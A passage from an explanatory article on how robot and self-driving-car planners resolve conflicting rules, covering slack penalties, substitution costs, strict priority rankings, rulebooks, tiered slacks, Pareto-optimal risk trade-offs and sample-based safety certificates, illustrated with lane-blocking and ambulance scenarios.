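Researchers use the term "partial satisfaction" for several ways of completing only part of a specification. Wu and Lyu apply it to methods that leave selected subformulas unsatisfied. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, define it as minimising the number of steps left to the end of a mission. If the second of three deliveries is impossible, a robot that may drop subformulas can skip it and make the third, but a robot that minimises the remaining steps may stop after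 the first.

Kamale and colleagues give an example where partial completion is useful. A robot must collect data in two regions and upload it at one station, then collect data in a third region and upload it at another station. If an obstacle blocks the way to the second station, an ordinary planner reports failure and the robot does nothing, although the user would presumably prefer to have the data from the first two regions.

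### Replacing a task at a price

A user may also accept a substitute for an impossible task. Kamale and colleagues let users list the substitutions they would accept and give each one a penalty. In their example, a robot should spend one time unit in region P1 and then two in P2. The user accepts these alternatives:

- two time units in Q1 instead of the visit to P1, with penalty d₁;
- two time units in S1 and one in S2 instead of the visit to P2, with penalty d₂.

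If only P2 is out of reach, the robot visits P1, then S1 and S2, and the plan's penalty is d₂. If both are out of reach, the robot uses both substitutes and the penalty is d₁ + d₂. Earlier methods replaced one step with one other step, so they couldn't replace one step with two, or two steps with three, as these plans do.

The software combines three graphs into one: the map of the robot's surroundings, the automaton for the specification, and a third automaton that tracks substitutions. Each combined state records where the robot is, how much of the mission it has completed, and whether it is in the middle of a substitution. A standard shortest-path search then finds the plan with the lowest penalty. The substitution automaton makes the combined graph larger. For example, a map with 4 cells and a specification automaton with 3 states produce up to 12 combined states, but adding a substitution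 automaton with 5 states could raise that to 60.

The same method can represent other relaxations, such as dropped steps and late deadlines, and Kamale and colleagues also consider the trade-off between changing tasks and delaying them. For the blocked lane, an engineer could allow two substitutes for driving on in the same lane: "pull out, pass the truck and pull back in", with a penalty of 5, and "turn round and take another street", with a penalty of 20. Setting these penalties still requires judgement, but the engineer is comparing actions that people can picture, whereas setting slack weights means comparing metres of clearance with metres over a line. However, the engineer has to think of every substitute in advance, and the map doesn't include the exact gap to the truck.

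### Caps and rules that stay hard

Penalties limit violations only indirectly, so a controller can break a soft rule by any amount if the alternatives score badly enough. In *Scenario MPC*, Wu and Lyu therefore put an upper limit on each slack variable. A rule that requires a distance of 2 units might have a slack of at most 1, so the distance can never fall below 1. A cap effectively splits a rule into a soft one at the distance engineers want and a hard one at the smallest distance they would accept.

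Wu and Lyu argue that this kind of relaxation suits rules that must apply without interruption, because it changes only a rule's threshold and never switches the rule off, even briefly.

Suppose the designer of the car behind the truck lets the clearance and line rules each slip by up to 0.2 m. The car can then pass by crossing the line by 0.1 to 0.2 m and leaving a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 m. If the caps are 0.1 m each, the rules can slip by only 0.2 m in total, but the street is 0.3 m too narrow, so the problem is infeasible again. Caps prevent large violations, but they bring back the need for a fallback.

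Caps can also help with mixed units. Dividing each slack by its cap gives a unitless number between 0 and 1, much like the scores that Buyukkocak and Aksaray use for deadlines. The caps then act as weights as well as limits. With a cap of 0.3 m for clearance and 0.6 m for the line, keeping full clearance uses half of the line's allowance, while staying inside the line uses all of the clearance allowance. Minimising the sum therefore makes the car cross the line. An engineer who doubled a cap only to allow for rare emergencies would also halve the penalty for every ordinary violation of that rule.

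Another safeguard is to give some rules no slack. In *Feasibility Restoration*, Wu and Lyu divide the specification into negotiable rules and a non-negotiable core. Their example of a core requirement is a robot's physical limits, but designers can also put safety rules in the core. For the blocked lane, the core might forbid touching the truck, while the 0.5 m clearance and the double line stay negotiable. No combination of weights could then make the car scrape the truck to save time.

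A core of hard rules works only while some plan satisfies all of them. If the core includes "never hit a pedestrian", the controller again finds no valid plan when a collision is unavoidable. If the designer makes that rule soft instead, the controller brakes as hard as it can, but a large enough reduction in other penalties could now outweigh the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A strict ranking, which compares plans by the most important rule before considering any other, would let the controller break the rule when it has to, without letting lower-ranked rules outweigh it.

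## Ranking rules by priority

In a strict ranking, a lower rule matters only when two plans tie on every rule above it. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

When the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car, a ranking with "do not hit people" at the top selects full braking, and no gain in comfort or punctuality can change that. The choice of units can't change it either, because a ranking compares metres only with metres and speeds only with speeds. Measuring progress in kilometres therefore no longer reverses the choice between passing and waiting in the blocked lane.

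### Rewards for the rules a plan keeps

An early method of this kind, minimum-violation planning, works with LTL rules and a finite map. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to overtake a parked one, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The method assigns a reward to each rule and searches for the plan whose satisfied rules have the largest total reward.

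If there are n rules and the i-th most important one earns 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, the totals reproduce a strict ranking. Three rules then earn 4, 2 and 1. On the four-cell map of the blocked lane, suppose that "never enter the truck's cell" comes first, "get past" second and "never enter the opposite lane" third:

| What the car does | Rules kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round through the opposite lane | truck, past | 4 + 2 = 6 |
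| Waits | truck, opposite lane | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Drives through the truck | past, opposite lane | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Satisfying the first rule adds more to a plan's score than satisfying the other two together, so no plan that drives through the truck can score highest. If the second and third rules swap priorities, waiting scores 6 and going round scores 5.

Tůmová and colleagues find the best plan with a single search. Trying every subset of n rules would take up to 2ⁿ searches, or 1,024 for ten rules. Their method combines the automata for all the rules into one automaton with a layer for each rule. A run may pass through a rule's layer and collect the reward, or skip the layer and forgo it. The software then searches for a loop with the highest reward that the robot can reach and repeat forever. The combined graph can still grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

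Their test is a simulated mission in which two drones and a ground vehicle try to rescue three captured units. Each rescue earns 10 and each vehicle that gets home earns 1, so saving all three vehicles is worth less than one rescue. No plan can rescue both the first and the second unit. The software found a plan that rescues the first and third units and sacrifices one drone, for a total of 32, as the researchers expected.

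This method also still works when a rule in the middle of the list is impossible to satisfy. Tůmová and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that finds the longest run of rules, counted from the top, that a controller can guarantee. If the third of five rules is impossible, the earlier approach guarantees the first two and leaves out the rest, while the reward method still tries to satisfy the fourth and fifth.

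However, a rule here is either kept or broken. A plan that crosses the line by a centimetre loses the same reward as one that drives on the wrong side for a kilometre, so when a violation is unavoidable, the reward does not favour a smaller one.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, a framework developed for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and larger the more it violates it. No situation is infeasible in this framework, so even if every outcome is terrible, the car must choose the least terrible one.

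The designer therefore has to decide what makes one violation worse than another. For a collision with a person, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest either the time spent above the limit or that time multiplied by the largest excess. The choice of measure can change which drive is better. Suppose one car drives at 55 km/h for 2 s and another at 50 km/h for 10 s. The first is worse if only the largest excess counts, but it is better on both of the suggested measures, with 2 s against 10 s and a product of 20 against 50.

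Any two rules in a rulebook stand in one of three relations:

- **Higher:** one rule takes precedence over the other.
- **Equal:** both have the same rank, and therefore the same relation to every other rule.
- **Incomparable:** the rulebook does not specify which takes precedence.

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher rule that x violates less. When every rule is either higher or lower than every other, this is the lexicographic order. When the rulebook doesn't rank some pairs of rules, two plans can be incomparable. For example, if x is better on clearance, y is better on lane keeping, and those two rules are unranked relative to each other, neither plan is at least as good as the other.

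Censi and colleagues treat these gaps as useful, since a regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. An engineer can fill them in with three operations:

1. **Refine the priorities** by placing one of two incomparable rules above the other.
2. **Combine rules of equal rank** into one, for example by adding their violations with positive weights.
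3. **Add a new rule** below all the existing ones.

They prove that none of these operations reverses a preference the rulebook already had. Adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom could reverse one, because the new rule might overrule an existing comparison.

nuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including such rare ones as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. They regard the place of human safety at the top as settled and almost everything below it as open to debate. In their view, engineers should not settle the priorities for safety and liability without public discussion.

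### Six rankings of the blocked lane

For the car behind the truck, the clearance and line rules could naturally be treated as incomparable. Suppose the progress rule ranks above both. Waiting is then worse than any pass that meets the deadline. Crossing the line by more than 0.3 m is also worse than crossing by 0.3 m, because the car already satisfies the clearance rule at 0.3 m. Every pass from 0 to 0.3 m over the line remains acceptable, and the rulebook doesn't rank one above another.

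A complete ranking leaves one answer. There are six ways to order three rules:

| Order, most important first | Result |
|---|---|
| Progress, clearance, line | crosses the line by 0.3 m |
| Clearance, progress, line | crosses the line by 0.3 m |
| Progress, line, clearance | passes the truck at 0.2 m |
| Line, progress, clearance | passes the truck at 0.2 m |
| Clearance, line, progress | waits |
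| Line, clearance, progress | waits |

The car can satisfy any two of the three rules, so the result depends only on which rule ranks lowest. When clearance ranks above the line rule, the car keeps its full clearance and violates the line rule by the whole 0.3 m, whereas squared penalties split that shortfall between the two rules.

How far the car breaks the lower rule depends on how the higher rule is written. If the higher rule is the 1 m gap from the Singapore handbook, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite, the car would cross the line by 0.8 m. If the higher rule is not to cross the line, the car would still pass, with a gap of 0.2 m.

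Censi and colleagues ran a version of this test with the planner for a Renault Zoe, using a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. Getting past the vehicle had the highest priority, and keeping the path short had the lowest. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left the full clearance. When the order of those two rules was reversed, the car stayed within its lane and passed closer to the vehicle. Swapping the two priorities had the intended effect in this test, but the researchers used only one obstacle and reported no solution times.

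### Relaxing the least important rules first

A vehicle with realistic steering and braking needs a controller that can search for such plans. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, combine a ranking with control barrier functions. They sort the rules into classes of equal rank and begin by making every rule a hard constraint. If no solution exists, the software gives slack to the rules in the lowest class and tries again. With three classes, where class 1 is the least important, it tries them in this order:

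none → 1 → 2 → 1 and 2 → 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 and 3 → all

The search stops at the first combination that works, so a rule in class 3 gets slack only if relaxing classes 1 and 2 together isn't enough.

Each attempt solves a small quadratic program at every time step. Each program usually takes less than 0.01 s, so a 10 s plan with 100 steps would take up to about a second. The number of combinations doubles with every added class. The dozen classes that Censi and colleagues envisage would give 4,096 combinations and could take over an hour in the worst case, although several processors could share the work.

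Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenarios. They also drew a path by hand for each scenario and checked whether the software could find a better one. Violation scores run from 0 to 1. The minimum-speed rule ranks lowest.

| Scenario | Plan | Violation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, pedestrian | computed | minimum speed 0.539 |
| | drawn by hand | minimum speed 0.682 |
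| Moving vehicle, two parked vehicles, two pedestrians | computed, in lane | minimum speed 0.646 |
| | computed, leaving the lane | lane 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| | drawn by hand | pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane 0.23, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22 |
| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, two pedestrians, one of them getting out | computed, leaving the lane | lane 0.058, minimum speed 0.359 |
| | drawn by hand | lane 0.025, moving-vehicle clearance 0.01 |
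| | computed to beat the drawn path | lane 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

All three hand-drawn paths failed because the software found a better one each time. A path fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. Xiao and colleagues warn that the test could reject too many acceptable drives and propose a "provisional pass" for close cases.

The table omits the first plan that the method found in the third scenario, in which the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This plan broke only the minimum-speed rule, so it was the best one under the ranking. Xiao and colleagues thought it might be undesirable, so they overrode their ranking by relaxing the lane and comfort rules as well, and the car went round. The ranking had the same effect as placing progress at the bottom in the blocked lane, and no algorithm that obeyed the ranking could have corrected this.

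Their way of comparing plans also differs from a full lexicographic order. It compares the highest class of rules that each plan violates and, if the classes are the same, the largest score within that class. If those scores are also equal, the plans count as equivalent, even if they differ on lower-priority rules.

### One optimisation per level

The standard method for a full lexicographic order solves one optimisation problem for each rule. The first problem minimises the violation of the top rule. The second minimises the violation of the next rule, with the first result as a constraint, and so on down the list. In the blocked lane with the order progress, clearance, line:

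1. The smallest possible progress violation is 0.
2. Among plans with a progress violation of 0, the smallest possible clearance violation is 0.
3. Among plans with both at 0, the smallest possible line violation is 0.3 m.

Each problem has a solution as long as the car has at least one possible action, because the rules appear as quantities to minimise and only earlier results act as constraints. But each rule adds another problem, with more constraints than the one before. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots with many joints can run such sequences a thousand times a second when each problem is a quadratic program. Driving problems are harder because they are nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Solving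 several of them in every control cycle takes longer and makes it harder for the solver to start from the previous cycle's solution.

### When weights reproduce a ranking

A single weighted sum would need only one optimisation, but it requires suitable weights. Such weights always exist for rules that a plan either keeps or breaks. The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 are an example.

For violations that can take any value, no fixed weights work in general. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example with two rules. One plan violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower by 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking prefers the first plan. For a weighted sum to agree, the weight w on the higher rule has to satisfy:

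0.001 · w > 98, and so w > 98,000

If the plans differed by 0.0001 on the higher rule, w would have to exceed 980,000. The difference can be arbitrarily small, so any finite weight may put some pair of plans in the wrong order.

Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding. They divide each rule's violations into a few levels, with level 0 for no violation, and give each rule its own group of binary digits in a single number. Their example also features a broken-down vehicle. It has two levels for collisions (0 and 1), seven for progress (0 to 6) and four for lane keeping (0 to 3), which take one, three and two digits. The score is:

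score = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane

Even the largest possible value for the lane, 3, is less than one step of progress. The largest total for progress and the lane, 4 · 6 + 3 = 27, is less than one step of collision. A lower score therefore always means a better plan under the ranking. The five plans in the example score as follows:

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
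| Passes and returns to its lane soonest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, makes the most progress, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The numbers become large as rules accumulate. Two hundred rules with eight levels each would need 600 binary digits. The usual number format for scientific computing represents whole numbers exactly up to 53 binary digits, enough for 17 such rules, but Halder and colleagues point out that programming libraries for longer integers are widely available.

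A bigger difficulty is that the score jumps from one value to another, so a solver can't follow its slope towards better plans. Halder and colleagues use random sampling instead. Their solver simulates hundreds of slightly different input sequences, shifts its guess towards those with low scores, and repeats with smaller variations. In one set of tests it ran 20 rounds of 250 to 400 samples each, or 5,000 to 8,000 simulated plans in total. The solver returns the best plan it has sampled, which isn't guaranteed to be the best possible.

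The rounding can also change the result. Halder and colleagues compared the exact lexicographic optimum with the rounded one in a simple test with eight ranked rules and a system with one state variable. In one scenario with coarse levels, the rounded solution violated the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average excess violation fell as they added levels.

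Halder and colleagues do not intend the ranking for ordinary driving. A normal planner first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule, and another program may then try to repair that plan. If both fail, the minimum-violation planner takes over. Because its plan breaks rules by design, they want an operator or an automated check to approve it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the approval had to come from a remote worker, a backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut could delay it.

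### Checking the weights after each plan

Weights that don't reproduce the ranking in general may still do so in a particular situation. With linear penalties, this depends on how much a small violation of the higher rule would reduce the violation of the lower one. In the blocked lane, a small violation of the clearance rule reduces the line violation by the same amount, so the plan matches the strict ranking whenever clearance has the larger weight.

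The required ratio of weights depends on how violations are measured. Suppose violation of the line rule is measured by distance over the line multiplied by time, and the car is over the line for 8 s. Giving up a centimetre of clearance then saves 8 centimetre-seconds, so the weight on clearance must be more than 8 times the weight on the line rule. If traffic slows the car and it spends 10 s over the line, the ratio must exceed 10. A ratio of 9 would preserve the ranking in the first case but reverse it in the second.

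Many solvers return these exchange rates, called multipliers, with the solution. After each plan, software can compare them with the weights to certify that the weights were large enough for that plan. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest such a check as future work for their controller. For a nonconvex driving problem, it would cover only small changes to the plan, such as passing a little wider, so it couldn't rule out that a quite different manoeuvre, such as waiting, ranks higher.

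### Tiers of slack in real time

The controller of Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work at the automated-truck company Torc Robotics, gives up strictness for speed. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers:

| Tier | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety | collisions, edge of the road |
| 2. Regulation | speed limit, traffic lights, route |
| 3. Comfort | braking, jerk, sideways acceleration |
| 4. Efficiency | distance to other vehicles in proportion to speed |

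Each tier has one slack variable at each of the 30 steps in a three-second plan, for a total of 120. The controller squares each slack and multiplies it by a weight that is orders of magnitude larger for each higher tier. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a bias towards the ranking, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

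The method uses squared penalties instead of exact linear ones because the solver ran more reliably with them. As usual with squared penalties, small violations remained, and compliance with the safety rules settled slightly below 100%.

Rules in the same tier share a slack that only has to cover the largest violation, so smaller violations add nothing to the penalty. As the constraints are written, the speed rule uses metres per second and the route rule uses metres, but both share the slack of tier 2. If a car has strayed 2 m beyond its permitted distance from the route, it can also exceed the speed limit by up to 2 m/s without further penalty. A strict ranking of the tiers wouldn't remove this problem with units, because it arises within a single tier.

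The researchers tested the controller on 150 recorded traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in a simulator where the other vehicles react. The controller planned ten times a second. The median solution time was 28 ms and the longest was 104 ms, slightly more than the 100 ms between plans. If the solver reaches its 90 ms limit, the controller uses the best plan found so far, after running it through the vehicle model to make sure the car can carry it out.

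Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But the gap was 2.9 points for staying off surfaces that a car can't drive on, 2.3 points for the speed limit and 2.1 points for staying on the drivable surface. These larger gaps arose mainly in scenarios where the controller's path differed most from the human's. In every cycle, the controller also records how far it relaxed each rule. An investigator could use such a record to tell a rule conflict from other causes of a stop.

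### Large losses for small gains

Under a strict ranking, any gain on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on a lower one. In the last two rows of the table from Xiao and colleagues, the hand-drawn path came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, with a violation of 0.01. The better path removed that violation but raised the minimum-speed violation to 0.742. An engineer might accept that trade if the 0.01 meant a real danger, but the ranking would require the same trade to remove a violation of 0.0001. Gains that small can be less than the error of the car's sensors, and then measurement noise determines which plan ranks highest.

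In a test by Censi and colleagues, the choice of top-priority rule determined which vehicle the car hit. They fed the planner two imaginary vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. With one rule for all collisions, measured by the speed at impact, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the engineers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

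Under the second ranking, the vehicle therefore chooses a faster collision to avoid blame. The difference in speed was probably small in this test, but the ranking doesn't limit it. Censi and colleagues present the example as capturing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A critic could reply that the people in both vehicles care more about how fast they collide than about who is liable.

A different kind of waste occurs if the controller maximises the margin on the top rule instead of minimising its violation. Suppose clearance is the top rule, the car measures it by the gap to the truck, and the opposite lane is 3.5 m wide. The car would then pass as far from the truck as it could, crossing the line by up to 3.5 m for a gap of 3.7 m, although the rule requires only 0.5 m. The lower rules would almost never affect the choice of plan, because they only break ties and two plans almost never have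 exactly the same gap.

The solution is to give every plan that satisfies a rule a violation score of zero. Censi and colleagues define the clearance violation as the larger of zero and the required gap minus the actual one. Halder and colleagues likewise penalize only negative robustness. All plans with a gap of at least 0.5 m then tie at zero, and the line rule breaks the tie in favor of the plan that crosses the line least. The result is again 0.3 m, as in the earlier table.

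Stopping at zero doesn't help if every plan violates the top rule. Suppose oncoming traffic lets the car cross the line by at most 0.2 m, so the gap to the truck can be at most 0.4 m, which is 0.1 m too small. A strict ranking with clearance above the line rule makes the car cross by the full 0.2 m. If the engineer instead treats all clearance shortfalls up to 0.2 m as equal, the line rule breaks the tie, and the car crosses by only 0.1 m, leaving a gap of 0.3 m. This is an improvement only if a 0.3 m gap is about as safe as a 0.4 m gap.

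Such thresholds reduce the sensitivity to tiny differences but don't remove it. Halder and colleagues argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as practically the same, while 10 km/h is much worse. But wherever the engineer sets the threshold, two nearly identical violations can fall on opposite sides of it, and that can decide the result. Their scheme also always distinguishes between keeping a rule and barely breaking it, so it would still accept any violation of lower rules, however large, to avoid breaking a higher rule by one centimetre.

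Giving the top-priority rule too few levels can be dangerous. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, every collision has level 1, whatever its speed. If a car using that scale couldn't avoid a pedestrian, all its plans would tie on the collision rule, and it would choose among them using the progress rule, which could favour braking less. Several levels based on impact speed or energy would prevent this.

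Designers can also place rules in groups of equal rank, so that a tiny gain on one no longer justifies a large loss on another. They must then decide how to trade off violations within a group. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that must change lanes before an intersection but has a stationary vehicle in its way. They use a weighted sum to combine a rule that penalises late lane changes with one that penalises sharp turns. Changing the weight changes the path, so designers still face the difficulty of choosing weights within the group. Xiao and colleagues instead score a group by its largest violation. A plan with violation scores of 0.4 and 0.1 then gets the same group score as one with 0.4 and 0.3, although the first is better on one rule and no worse on the other. The proof that combining rules preserves existing preferences doesn't cover this method, because it requires a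 combined score that rises whenever either violation does.

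## Choosing among possible compromises

A strict ranking determines in advance which rule to break when rules conflict. This can lead to poor choices when a car puts several people at risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car while an ambulance is following close behind it. The table gives made-up collision risks for four plans.

| Plan | Collision with pedestrian | Collision with ambulance |
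|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 1% | 30% |
| Brake gently | 10% | 5% |
| Slow down and steer round | 3% | 4% |
| Keep speed | 40% | 1% |

A ranking that puts the pedestrian first selects hard braking, which lowers the pedestrian's risk from 3% to 1% but raises the ambulance's from 4% to 30%. A ranking that puts the ambulance first selects keeping speed, which is even worse. Neither selects steering round, although that plan is nearly the best for both.

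### Plans that no other plan beats

Pareto optimality compares plans without a ranking. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. Gentle braking is not Pareto optimal, because steering round is safer for both the pedestrian and the ambulance. The other three plans are Pareto optimal. Even keeping speed qualifies, because no other plan is quite as safe for the ambulance. The test removes only plans that are needlessly bad, so someone still has to choose among the rest.

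Wu and Lyu object to fixed rankings because they prevent a controller from adapting its trade-offs to the context. Their controller in *Feasibility Restoration*, from March 2026, first minimises total slack, as described earlier. It then compares all plans within an allowance, α, of that minimum by the risk to each road user:

risk = probability of collision × severity × vulnerability

The software estimates the probability by adding random noise to each road user's predicted velocity, simulating many possible movements, and counting how often the car comes too close. Severity depends on the masses involved and the relative speed at contact. Vulnerability is 0.91 for a pedestrian, 0.40 for a car and 0.30 for an ambulance.

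Comparing risks can help choose between plans whose total violations are equal. In the blocked lane, all plans that cross the line by 0 to 0.3 m have the same total violation. If the opposite lane is empty, crossing the line endangers nobody, but passing closer to the truck could injure someone standing beside it. The only Pareto optimal plan among these is then to cross by the full 0.3 m.

The controller can't examine every plan, so it uses the ε-constraint method. It minimises the risk to one road user while setting upper limits on the risks to the others, and repeats this with different limits and different road users. In the opening example, the software might minimise the ambulance's risk. The resulting plan is then to brake hard if the pedestrian's risk is limited to 2%, steer round the pedestrian if the limit is 5%, and keep speed if it is 50%.

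The software removes any plan that another plan beats, then chooses the remaining plan whose inputs differ least from those of a nominal controller. This avoids explicit priorities, but it can still favour one road user over another. In the example, if the nominal controller would keep the vehicle's speed unchanged, the software would choose that plan, which has a 40% chance of hitting the pedestrian.

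### An ambulance, a pedestrian and a runaway car

Wu and Lyu tested the controller in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a car with an ambulance behind it approaches an intersection, and parked vehicles leave no room to pull over. A pedestrian starts to cross just as the car is about to enter. The car's negotiable rules are to reach the far side and to keep 2 m from both the pedestrian and the ambulance.

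Wu and Lyu compare four ways of resolving the conflict:

- The car bears left and accelerates. It avoids the pedestrian, but its speed would make a collision more severe.
- The car bears right without braking, which may expose it to more risk in the intersection.
- The car brakes abruptly and stops in line with the pedestrian's path, where the ambulance may also hit it from behind.
- The car turns gradually left while slowing smoothly.

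Only the last of these is Pareto optimal. The others are also feasible once the rules have slack, so Wu and Lyu consider the first stage insufficient.

In the second scenario, the car is waiting at a red light behind two other vehicles when an out-of-control vehicle approaches fast from behind. A cyclist is coming the other way. The car could escape into an emergency lane, but a traffic rule forbids it. With the first stage alone, the car edges slightly into that lane, which needs the least slack. With both stages, it accelerates and steers further in to get clear sooner. This breaks the lane rule by more than the minimum, but keeps the slack on the two distance rules at or near zero for as long as possible. By the controller's own risk scores, this plan was safer than the one that broke the rules least.

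These are only two scenarios, and the comparison of plans is largely qualitative. The only non-negotiable rule in either scenario was to stay within the drivable area, so the design protects the pedestrian less than the term "non-negotiable" might suggest. Wu and Lyu set α to 4, so in the first scenario the extra slack alone was enough to cancel both 2 m distances. Only the risk scores then discouraged the car from driving close to the pedestrian.

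Severity in those scores depends on the "reduced mass" of the two colliding bodies, which is 67 kg for the 1,500 kg car and a 70 kg pedestrian, and 1,154 kg for the car and a 5,000 kg ambulance. At the same probability and impact speed, the ambulance's risk is therefore nearly six times as high as the pedestrian's, even after the adjustment for vulnerability. This would mislead anyone who compared the two risks directly, but it doesn't affect which plans are Pareto optimal, because the method never adds the two risks together.

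### Risks to other road users

In *Scenario MPC* (September 2026), Wu and Lyu argue that minimising a car's own rule violations ignores who bears the consequences. They limit how far the car may violate each rule and define a separate penalty for each nearby road user, equal to the share of sampled futures in which the car comes too close to them.

They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with another version of the ambulance scenario. The car had to stay in its lane, keep 5 m from the ambulance, and keep 3 m from a pedestrian who suddenly appeared. When the car used emergency braking as its fallback, it collided with the ambulance. When it minimised total slack, it braked slowly and nearly hit the pedestrian. With the Pareto method, it left its lane and passed the pedestrian with room to spare.

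Each cost comes from only ten samples, so it can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. A plan with a true collision risk of 5% has a 60% chance of showing no collisions in ten samples.

The method is also slow. For n road users and d limits on each risk, the software solves n · dⁿ⁻¹ problems. In a second test, a motorway emergency with three other road users and five limits, it solved 75 problems in an average of 44.8 s. With five road users, it would have to solve 3,125 problems, which would take about half an hour at the same speed. The simulated car needed a new input every 0.1 s, so Wu and Lyu computed the plans offline. An ordinary plan that kept every rule took about 0.15 s to compute.

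### What clean samples can prove

A plan that keeps every rule in ten sampled futures may fail in the eleventh. Wu and Lyu therefore test such a plan on M new samples. If it keeps every rule in all of them, they can state with confidence 1 − β that its violation rate is at most ε, provided that:

M ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

If the true violation rate were above 5%, each sample would have less than a 95% chance of being clean, meaning free of violations, and the chance of 90 clean samples in a row would be below 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. Ninety clean samples therefore support a violation rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. For 95% confidence in the same limit, 59 are enough. To show a rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, the software would need 4,603. If even one sample contains a violation, the plan gets no certificate, although its true rate may still be below the limit.

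The proof assumes that the samples are independent of one another and of those used to choose the plan, and that they come from the same probability distribution as the road users' actual behaviour. Nobody has to know that distribution, but the software must be able to sample from it. Wu and Lyu generated their samples by adding random noise to each road user's expected control inputs. If real pedestrians sometimes turn round and run back but the generator never produces this, samples without violations give no evidence about that risk, however many are drawn.

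Wu and Lyu checked the certificate over 30 simulated runs. In 251 cases a plan passed the test with 59 samples, and they estimated its violation rate from another 10,000 samples. The estimated rate was below 5% in 250 of the 251 cases. The extra samples came from the same generator, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the samples are realistic.

A limit of 5% is also loose for a plan that covers only two seconds of driving. More importantly, the certificate applies only to plans that keep every rule without slack, so when the rules conflict, the controller has no certificate for the compromise it chooses.

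### Ranking plans with uncertain outcomes

Rankings can also take uncertainty into account. The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Each rule gets a threshold and a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violations into a single number. This could be the average violation, the worst case, or the level that the violation stays within with a chosen probability. A plan's score on the rule is:

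max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold tie, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. In the opening example, if the threshold for collisions is 5%, a ranking that puts the pedestrian first would select steering round.

The method also accounts for people who react to the car. In Wongpiromsarn's example, which uses illustrative probabilities, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Someone might step into the road by accident, and some pedestrians would cross if the car slowed down, thinking it was giving way.

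| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13.2 m/s | traffic flow |
| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | – | lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because more people step out. The ranking puts pedestrians first and lane keeping second, but any of the four plans can come out on top:

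- If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping speed is best because it breaks no other rule.
- If the designer requires a smaller chance, the car brakes hard or moves sideways, depending on whether a 1 m deviation is within the threshold for lane keeping.
- If the designer looks only at the worst case and accepts impacts of up to 14 m/s, slowing gently is best, provided that moving 1 m sideways counts as a violation.

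Wongpiromsarn concludes that there is "no universally best" plan. A regulator who published only the order of the rules would therefore leave most of the choice of plan to whoever sets the thresholds.

### Asking people which drive is better

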